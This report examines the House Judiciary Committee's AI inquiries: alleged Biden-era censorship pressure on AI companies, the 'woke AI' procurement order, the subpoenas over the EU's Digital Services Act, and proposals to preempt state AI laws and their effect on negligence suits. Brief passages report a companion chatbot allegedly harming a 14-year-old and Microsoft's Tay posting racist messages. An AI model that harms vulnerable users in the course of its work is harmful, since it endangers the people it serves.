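Jordan turned next to research grants. He chaired the Select Subcommittee on the Weaponization of the Federal Government, a temporary Judiciary panel that closed in January 2025. On 6 February 2024 the subcommittee published a staff report on a National Science Foundation (NSF) program called "Trust & Authenticity in Communication Systems". The Washington Examiner's *House weaponization panel subpoenas National Science Foundation over misinformation research* (2024) describes three of the university projects.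 A fourth grant went to Meedan, a nonprofit that supports fact-checkers.

| Project | Recipient | NSF funding | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| CourseCorrect | University of Wisconsin–Madison | $5.75 million | First guidance on vaccine and COVID-19 misinformation, later fact-checking on food safety |
| Co-Insights | Meedan | $5.75 million | Helping fact-checkers find and answer false claims |
| WiseDex | University of Michigan | $750,000 | Using crowds and AI to flag more harmful misinformation |
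| Search Lit | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | $750,000 | Teaching people to recognize misinformation |

The report's best evidence was the Michigan team's pitch to the NSF, which offered platforms a way of "externalizing the difficult responsibility of censorship". The report also quoted an MIT researcher's worry that "broad swaths of the public" could not sort truth from fiction online, and emails in which researchers said misinformation was more likely to fool Republicans and veterans. These passages show that some researchers held condescending views and that one team was willing to call its own product censorship, but they don't show that the NSF told any platform to remove anything. WiseDex did not win second-phase funding, and platforms could have ignored any of these tools.

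Hours after publishing the report, the subcommittee subpoenaed the NSF. Jordan complained that the NSF had not produced "the highest priority documents". The agency told the Washington Examiner that it "does not engage in censorship" and has no role in content policies. It said Congress had directed it to study technologies such as deepfakes.

Three Democrats on the House Science Committee, which has jurisdiction over the NSF, accused Jordan of intimidating scientists. In *Ranking Members Lofgren, Foushee, and Stevens React to Republican Judiciary Committee Targeting* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2024), they said that online mobs had sent death threats to researchers, including students. Jordan was entitled to ask how an agency spends public money, but a hostile investigation also suppresses speech if it frightens researchers away from a lawful subject.

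In December 2024, the committee and the subcommittee applied the argument to AI models in a staff report titled *Censorship's Next Frontier*. The report accused the Biden administration of pressing developers to restrict their models, paying for AI tools that could police speech, and working with foreign regulators who wanted similar controls. It recommended that the government stay out of private decisions about "misinformation" and "bias" in algorithms and training data, stop funding related research, and avoid regulations that would give officials leverage over companies.

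### The letters to sixteen companies

On 13 March 2025, Jordan wrote to sixteen companies: Adobe, Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. He asked for all their documents and communications with the Biden administration about content moderation and suppression. The committee said it wanted to learn how far the executive branch had "coerced or colluded with" AI companies, according to the Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The request covered the period from January 2020, a year before Biden took office, to January 2025. The companies had until 27 March to answer.

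As evidence, the letters cited Biden-era efforts to "advance equity" in AI and to reduce "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination". The main such policies were the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of voluntary commitments that companies began signing in July 2023, and Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The sixteen recipients are the same sixteen companies that signed the commitments. This probably explains why Elon Musk's xAI, which never signed, got no letter, although some commentators suspected favoritism.

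Jordan sent the AI companies letters rather than subpoenas, so the companies had no legal duty to reply. The committee's announcement called the requests letters, and so does its index, the House Judiciary Committee's *Letters*, which labels subpoenas as such. The index includes a subpoena sent to Alphabet a week earlier about an alleged censorship campaign with the Biden administration. Some news outlets wrongly reported that Jordan had subpoenaed the AI companies, including Engadget in *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*.

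The index runs to July 2026 and lists no subpoena following up on the AI letters. One may still exist, because the index omits a subpoena that Jordan sent OpenAI in November 2025 about foreign governments. There is no public account of what the sixteen companies handed over, and the committee does not appear to have published a report based on their replies. Jordan can still subpoena the companies until this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

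### From "reduce harmful bias" to "censored Americans"

Jordan's conclusion depends on five claims, and the evidence for them varies a great deal.

1. *Officials asked AI companies to reduce harmful bias.* They did, openly. The companies that signed the 2023 commitments promised to prioritize research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination.
2. *Reducing bias meant restricting lawful speech.* This is partly true. Much of the work concerned errors, such as a hiring tool that ranks women lower or a face recognition system that misidentifies Black people. But companies also trained chatbots not to produce slurs and stereotypes, which are usually lawful speech, and officials seldom said where bias ended and an unpopular opinion began.
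3. *Officials backed the request with a threat.* The evidence here is thin. The commitments carried no penalty. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to report safety test results, but it did not tell them which opinions a model could express. In April 2023 the FTC and three other agencies did warn that they would enforce existing law against automated systems. That was a threat, but it was aimed at illegal discrimination.
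4. *Companies changed their models because of the threat.* The timing counts against this. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its release, because it was posting racist messages. OpenAI was training models to give less toxic answers by January 2022, before any of the policies above. Companies also had customers and advertisers to worry about.
5. *The changes censored Americans.* A chatbot that declines to write something has not deleted anyone's post, and the user can write it without help. The First Amendment also protects the right to receive information, so a government order to make every chatbot avoid a subject would still be a serious violation. The company would have the most direct claim, because the government would be controlling its product's output.

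On the public evidence, the argument fails at the third and fourth claims. Private messages could change that, as they did for social media. Mark Zuckerberg told Jordan in August 2024 that senior Biden officials had repeatedly pressured Meta for months to take down COVID-19 posts, including humor and satire. Alphabet told the committee much the same about YouTube in September 2025. This is the best reason to take Jordan's suspicion about AI seriously. Yet Zuckerberg also said the decisions were Meta's own, and Alphabet said it had continued to set its policies independently. Their admissions therefore don't settle whether government pressure caused the removals, the question on which the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lost.

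The committee replies that compliance with pressure from a powerful government is rarely voluntary, and that *Murthy* did not clear the Biden administration. Both points are correct, and *Bantam Books* shows that a polite request can be a threat. But the Rhode Island commission in that case named specific books and sent the police, and the committee has not yet published evidence of anything comparable involving an AI model.

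Some civil liberties groups accept part of the committee's concern. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which supported neither side in *Murthy*, argued that officials may share information with platforms but may not coerce them, and that courts should look closely at the facts of each exchange. A rule requiring agencies to publish their requests to AI companies would address the concern without treating every request as unlawful.

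### The "woke AI" order

The second Trump administration adopted much of the committee's view. In April 2025 the NSF said it would no longer support research on combating misinformation that could be used to infringe Americans' speech rights. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the word "safety" from the name of the government's AI Safety Institute and said officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The institute was best known for testing models for dangerous capabilities, so Lutnick's complaint went well beyond bias.

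On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it describes diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts models. A vendor may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If an agency ends a vendor's contract for breaking these rules, it can charge the vendor the cost of shutting the system down.

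Critics said this was the same pressure Republicans had condemned. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, urged AI companies to resist, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, objected to the government deciding what counts as truth for AI models. The order makes money depend on a view about content, which Biden's voluntary commitments did not do.

Defenders reply that the government is a customer and may decide what it buys. The order says that officials should hesitate to regulate models sold to the public. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, argued that the order didn't ban an ideological agenda and mostly required companies to disclose how they steer their models. Vendors can meet much of the requirement by providing documentation such as a model's instructions.

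Existing law supports much of the defenders' case. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society*, a 2013 case about AIDS funding, the Supreme Court let the government define what its money pays for but not use the money to control what recipients say elsewhere. The order is therefore legally strong if a company can sell agencies a neutral version and leave its public model alone, but weaker if an agency uses a contract to change the model everyone else gets. Developers often build one model for all their customers, so the order could affect other users even if nobody intends it to.

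### The campaign against European rules

Jordan makes the same spillover argument against the European Union, and in that case he has used subpoenas. In February 2025 he subpoenaed eight companies for their communications with foreign governments about rules on speech: Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Rumble, TikTok and X Corp., according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Subpoenas Big Tech for Information on Foreign Censorship* (2025). Further subpoenas went to Reddit in April 2025 and OpenAI in November, according to the committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026).

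Jordan's main target is the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law that requires platforms to act on illegal content they know about, explain their moderation decisions and let users appeal. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce broader risks, including risks to elections, and can be fined up to 6 percent of worldwide revenue. Jordan told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that policies adopted to satisfy such rules are "generally global in scope", according to Bloomberg Government's *Key House Republican Presses OpenAI’s CEO Over Foreign Rules* (2025). An American could therefore lose access to lawful speech because of a European regulator.

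According to MLex's *US House Judiciary Chair Jordan subpoenas OpenAI's communications to foreign governments* (2025), Jordan's letter tied OpenAI to the inquiry by treating ChatGPT as a "very large online platform" under the DSA. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had not yet given ChatGPT that status. It was considering doing so because OpenAI had reported about 120 million monthly European users of ChatGPT's search feature, over the threshold of 45 million.

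The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat* (2025), a staff report published in July, argued that the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) compels global censorship. One of its strongest examples was a European Commission workshop that presented "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. A second staff report on the DSA, published in February 2026, described more than 100 closed-door meetings since at least 2020 in which the Commission allegedly pressed platforms to change their worldwide rules. According to the House Judiciary Committee's *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026), platforms responded by suppressing true information and political speech about COVID-19, migration and transgender issues.

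NetChoice, a trade association for technology companies, backed the committee's findings. It objected in particular to "trusted flaggers", organizations whose complaints platforms must handle first, because governments fund many of them. Its members have a financial interest in weaker European rules, but it is reasonable to worry about one set of rules for the whole world.

The committee overstates some of its evidence. It called the Commission's December 2025 fine against X "obvious retaliation" for protecting free speech. Euronews (2026) reported that the stated grounds for the €120 million fine were deceptive design, poor transparency in advertising and restricted access for researchers, none of which involves a failure to delete posts. The February report also alleged interference in Irish elections, but The Journal, an Irish news site, found no specific example of pre-election censorship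 in it, only meetings between the media regulator and platforms to assess the risk of misinformation.

In *Debunking Republicans’ Misleading Report on the EU’s Digital Services Act (DSA)*, House Judiciary Committee Democrats compared the DSA's duty to remove illegal content with American laws on child abuse images and copyright. The comparison works for removal duties, but European countries ban some speech that the First Amendment protects, such as certain kinds of hate speech. Public Knowledge argued in *The Censorship Alarm Is Ringing in the Wrong Direction* that Congress was ignoring worse threats to speech at home.

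On 16 March 2026, Jordan reminded ten companies by letter that their subpoenas were still in force. The recipients were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Reddit, Rumble, TikTok and xAI, which by then owned X. They had already produced thousands of documents, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026). Jordan acted after Politico reported that a senior DSA official had told European regulators that colleagues were moving to an encrypted app with auto-deleting messages. He told the companies to preserve those messages too.

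Very little of this campaign concerns the EU's AI Act, which sets safety and transparency requirements for AI systems. The letter to Apple (House Judiciary Committee, 2026) mentions the DSA but not the AI Act. Although OpenAI and xAI develop AI, Jordan was mostly interested here in how online services handle speech.

The same letter says the Commission has "failed to offer a rebuttal", but Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had called the allegations "completely unfounded" the month before. He said the DSA protects free expression "against the digital giants", according to Agence Europe's *United States slams European Digital Services Act*. In 2025 he had pointed out that the law helped users overturn millions of unjustified removals on platforms such as Meta and TikTok, according to CADE's *Brussels rebukes US over claims of EU censorship*. Those reversals show that the DSA can restore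 speech as well as restrict it, but they don't settle whether private pressure from the Commission changed what Americans could post. That would require a reply to each of the committee's documents.

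## Overriding state AI laws, and what happens to liability

Jordan objects that European regulators set rules that affect Americans. Darrell Issa makes a similar complaint about his own state, California, whose AI laws can change products used in the other forty-nine. Many Republicans favor preemption as the remedy, in which federal law displaces state law. Because the Constitution makes federal law supreme, Congress can pass a statute that says which state laws it overrides. Lawyers call this express preemption, and Congress usually pairs it with a federal rule on the same subject. A moratorium stops states from making or enforcing certain laws for a fixed period, and Congress can impose one without replacing them.

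The debate often depends on whether a state law governs the development of AI, meaning how a company trains and tests a model, or its use by hospitals, employers, schools and others. Companies generally train one model for the whole country, so one state's development law can affect everyone, while the effects of a law on how local hospitals use AI mostly stay within the state.

### The 2024 task force

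House leaders set up a bipartisan task force on AI in February 2024, with twelve members from each party. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, was chair and Ted Lieu was co-chair. Lieu was one of four Judiciary members on the task force, along with Republicans Issa, Laurel Lee and Ben Cline of Virginia.

The task force made more than 80 recommendations in December 2024, but it took no side on preemption. Its members called preemption a tool Congress could use and warned that it raised complex legal and policy questions. They noted that a federal law can set minimum standards that states may exceed, or it can bar states from going further than the federal standard. They recommended a study of the federal and state rules that already applied to AI. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws five months later, before such a study had been completed.

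### The ten-year moratorium

The Energy and Commerce Committee wrote the moratorium. It appeared in a memo that the committee's majority staff published on 11 May 2025, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The committee put it in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill containing much of President Trump's agenda, alongside $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernize its computer systems. A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but Senate rules restrict provisions that have little to do with the budget.

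The Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), which opposes the measure, reprints the text that the House passed. For ten years, no state or locality could have enforced a law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The last category included any software whose score or recommendation materially influences a human decision, such as tools for screening tenants or job applicants. States could still have enforced laws that helped companies deploy AI. IAPP reported that the drafters also exempted laws with criminal penalties shortly before the vote.

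The House passed the bill 215–214 on 22 May. Thomas Massie of Kentucky was the only Judiciary Republican to vote no, mainly over the federal deficit. Lee and Russell Fry of South Carolina also sat on Energy and Commerce, which had approved its part of the bill on party lines. These votes are weak evidence of members' views on the moratorium, which took up about two of the bill's roughly 1,000 pages. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who was not on Judiciary, said afterward that she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill if she had.

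In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants. Some Republicans objected to risking that money, and others thought their states had valuable AI laws, according to Axios (2025). Marsha Blackburn agreed with Cruz on a weaker version, then abandoned the deal and moved to strike the whole provision. The Senate voted 99–1 for her amendment on 1 July. Even Cruz voted for it once his deal had collapsed, so the margin overstates the opposition to the moratorium. The House accepted the bill without the moratorium on 3 July, and Trump signed it the next day (Inside Privacy).

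### The hearing on California and the states

Issa's subcommittee took up the question on 18 September 2025 in a hearing titled "AI at a Crossroads: A Nationwide Strategy or Californication?" Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley, took "a little bit of exception" to the title and pointed out that 32 of the top 50 AI companies were in California. Issa said the hearing would perhaps be the last of many on AI before the committee marked up legislation.

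Issa argued that a "patchwork" of conflicting state laws would make companies hesitate to release new technology, and that the United States would lose its lead over China. He said all fifty states had adopted some form of AI regulation and put the total at around a thousand pieces of legislation. That figure overstates the problem, because the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* gives about the same number for bills "enacted or pending", and most pending bills never become law. Nobody at the hearing said how many laws in force conflicted.

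Lieu, a Democrat, best illustrated the patchwork problem. He imagined one state requiring no tests of a new model, a second requiring tests in 27 specific areas and a third requiring 35, and asked how a company with a single model could cope. Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis and the Democrats' main ally on the panel, admitted it would be very challenging. He said he opposed broad preemption but not all preemption, and would welcome a reasonable federal AI law.

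Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas School of Law, made a constitutional case for keeping states out of AI development. He argued that training the most advanced models affects national security and economic stability, which the founders entrusted to the federal government. For example, he said AI has made biological weapons easier to create, and the country would need first-rate AI to defend against them. He also argued that a state's authority ends at its border, so California may not choose the AI that Texans use. He did not object to states regulating how people use AI within their borders, such as in schools.

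In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the farmers it affected were in other states. Frazier argued that AI is different because farmers can afford to build new pens for one state's market, whereas training a second model for one state would cost a billion dollars. But many state rules don't require a second model. SB 53, the bill then before California's governor, mostly required developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Frazier himself called it the "least bad" state bill on AI development he had seen. His argument is a good reason for Congress to act, and few people doubt that Congress has the power, but it is a much weaker reason to think the Constitution already forbids these state laws.

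Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Congress it could try another moratorium or override specific kinds of state law. If it chose the latter, he would first override state rules on the most advanced models, then state requirements for bias audits and impact assessments, leaving existing civil rights law in force. For the rest, he wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to run a working group to develop consistent standards and definitions. Lofgren doubted that NIST could do this after the 2025 staff cuts.

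Thierer asked whether anyone would want fifty versions of the Food and Drug Administration. The comparison works against a moratorium, since Congress created a federal agency to approve drugs and did not simply tell states to stop regulating them. Jamie Raskin pressed this point by asking Richards whether Congress had ever overridden state laws while it was still considering a subject, and Richards couldn't think of a case. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which Thierer had mentioned earlier, is a partial precedent. It stopped states from imposing new taxes on internet access and put no federal tax in their place. But it covered one kind of tax, not everything a state might do about a technology.

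Richards said states had pioneered much of the law that made people willing to trust the internet. They were the first to require companies to publish privacy policies and tell customers about data breaches. Without such laws, he said, people would still be afraid to give Amazon a credit card number. He couldn't prove that, because online shopping was growing before most of these laws existed. But states did act on privacy while Congress failed to pass a general law, and the industry prospered anyway. Deborah Ross gave newer examples: Alabama had extended its child abuse image law to AI, Nevada had barred AI from providing mental health care, and New Hampshire had restricted election deepfakes.

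By the end, several Republicans had moved away from the House's text. Lofgren objected to preempting state laws before Congress had a replacement ready, and Issa said he completely agreed that this would not be well received. Cline wanted copyright and other general laws to stay in force during any pause. Kevin Kiley of California doubted that his state's legislature could regulate AI competently, but he liked SB 53's incident reports and safety disclosures. Carnegie Endowment (2025) took a similar middle position that month. It found universal preemption probably unnecessary for now and suggested that Congress start with national security risks.

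### Could an injured family still sue?

Hank Johnson warned in his opening statement about common-law liability, the duty to pay for harm under judge-made rules such as negligence, which apply even where no legislature has addressed AI. Parents who blamed online products for their children's deaths were in the audience. One was Megan Garcia, whose son Sewell Setzer took his own life at 14. She blamed prolonged abuse by a chatbot and was suing its maker, Character Technologies, and Google.

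Johnson said that if Congress preempts state AI laws, it also preempts the common law unless it explicitly says otherwise. He relied on *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a catheter that burst in a patient's artery. Federal law barred states from adding "requirements" to the federal ones for approved medical devices. The Supreme Court held that this word normally includes common-law duties, so the patient could not sue for negligence.

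Issa put the opposite rule to Frazier, that the common law survives unless Congress expressly overrides it. Frazier agreed, "absent very clear language". Neither rule holds in every case, because the result depends on the words Congress uses. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court let a man sue over his wife's death from a boat propeller, although a federal boat safety statute overrode any state "law or regulation" setting a different standard. The Court reasoned that this phrase most naturally means statutes and regulations. A separate clause in the statute preserved common-law claims.

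Suppose a 15-year-old seriously injures himself after months of talking to a companion chatbot. His parents sue the company for negligence. They have to prove that the company owed him reasonable care, and that its failure to provide that care caused his injury. They say that it marketed the chatbot to teenagers, did not check ages and ignored his messages about hurting himself.

**(a) A broad ban on state AI regulation.** The company would ask the court to dismiss the case, arguing that a verdict would force it to redesign the chatbot and that the state would be regulating AI through its courts. If Congress had banned state "requirements", *Riegel* would strongly support that argument. If it had banned any "law or regulation", the parents could cite *Sprietsma* in response, though without a clause preserving common-law claims their position would be weaker than the widower's. They might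 win, but only after an expensive fight over preemption before the court considered what happened to their son. Richards warned that companies would raise this defense in every case. If the parents lost, the deadline for suing could also pass before a ten-year ban ended.

**(b) Under a ban with a saving clause for general law**, the parents should be able to proceed, because negligence law is not specific to AI. They probably could no longer rely on any state law written for chatbots, such as a duty to refer suicidal users to a crisis line, and would have to persuade a jury that reasonable care required that referral.

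How safe general laws are depends on the drafting, and the 2025 text was poorly drafted. It protected a general law if that law treated AI in the same way as other systems with "comparable functions". *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, an unsigned Senate Commerce Committee brief opposing the text, argued that this protected nothing because AI usually replaces a person rather than another system. That goes too far, since negligence law would treat an AI chatbot and a simple scripted one in the same way. A worse problem was that the text joined its conditions with "and". Read literally, it saved a civil law only if that law's main purpose was also to help deploy AI or cut red tape for it, and negligence law has no such purpose. A court might have rejected that reading because it would have left the protection for general laws with very little effect.

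The R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* says courts might read ambiguous wording narrowly because of a presumption against preemption. But the Supreme Court said in 2016 that it does not apply that presumption to a statute with an express preemption clause. LawAI, a legal research group, found little case law on what "generally applicable" would mean for AI and expects courts to disagree.

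**(c) A ban limited to model development.** The parents' claims about marketing, age checks and ignored warnings would probably survive, because they concern how the company offered its product to the public. A claim that the company trained the chatbot to keep lonely teenagers talking would be at greater risk, because training is development. Many companies adjust a general model to play a character, which could count as development or as part of offering the product. The parents' lawyers would therefore build the case around what the company did after training, even if its worst decision came earlier.

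Johnson was right that a federal law overriding state AI laws could block common-law claims, but wrong to treat this as automatic. Congress could remove most of the danger by stating in the law that it does not displace those claims. Issa seemed willing to do so, and he closed by telling the families that no law the committee passed should stop lawsuits like theirs.

### The executive order and the proposals of 2026

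House Republican leaders tried and failed to add a provision overriding state AI laws to the annual defense bill late in 2025. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. He told the Justice Department, which Judiciary oversees, to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome, and he threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would still leave states free to protect children and to decide how their own agencies use AI.

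An executive order cannot cancel a state law. The privacy group EPIC has fought each federal attempt at preemption since that December and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right about the president, but an agency can sometimes override state law if Congress has given it the power to do so. Congress has passed no general AI statute granting that power, so the administration has to rely mostly on lawsuits and money. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* calls Colorado the test case. Thierer had told the subcommittee that Colorado's own governor wanted Congress to preempt laws like his state's.

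On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework for legislation, which House Republican leaders welcomed in a joint statement. It proposed to bar states from regulating AI development but to keep general laws against fraud and harm to children. It also proposed that states should not penalize developers when other people use their models to break the law. That protection would matter a great deal to someone who wanted to sue a developer over a voice-cloning scam, but much less to the parents in the example above, who blame the company's own conduct.

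Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill on 4 June. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, it offers federal rules in exchange for limiting state laws. The word "targeting" should also help people who sue for negligence, because negligence law is not aimed at AI.

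*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The preemption may also last longer than three years. Congress first blocked taxes on internet access for three years, then kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

The June draft was not yet a formal bill, so it had not been referred to a committee. In July a bipartisan group introduced a narrower bill on audits and transparency reports for the most advanced developers, drawn from a broader proposal called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The Judiciary Committee does not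 appear to have voted on any bill to override state AI laws, a year after Issa said markups were near.

### Lawsuits over data centers

The committee did schedule a vote on H.R. 8037, the Protect American AI Act, which would restrict a different kind of lawsuit: challenges to environmental approvals for data centers. Federal agencies generally have to study a project's environmental effects before approving it, and opponents can delay construction by arguing in court that the study was inadequate. The bill would not affect lawsuits by people who say an AI product injured them.

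House leaders referred H.R. 8037 to both Judiciary and Energy and Commerce. Judiciary put it on the agenda for its 26 March 2026 markup with six other bills. The committee approved the other six, but Congress Docket (2026) records no vote on H.R. 8037.
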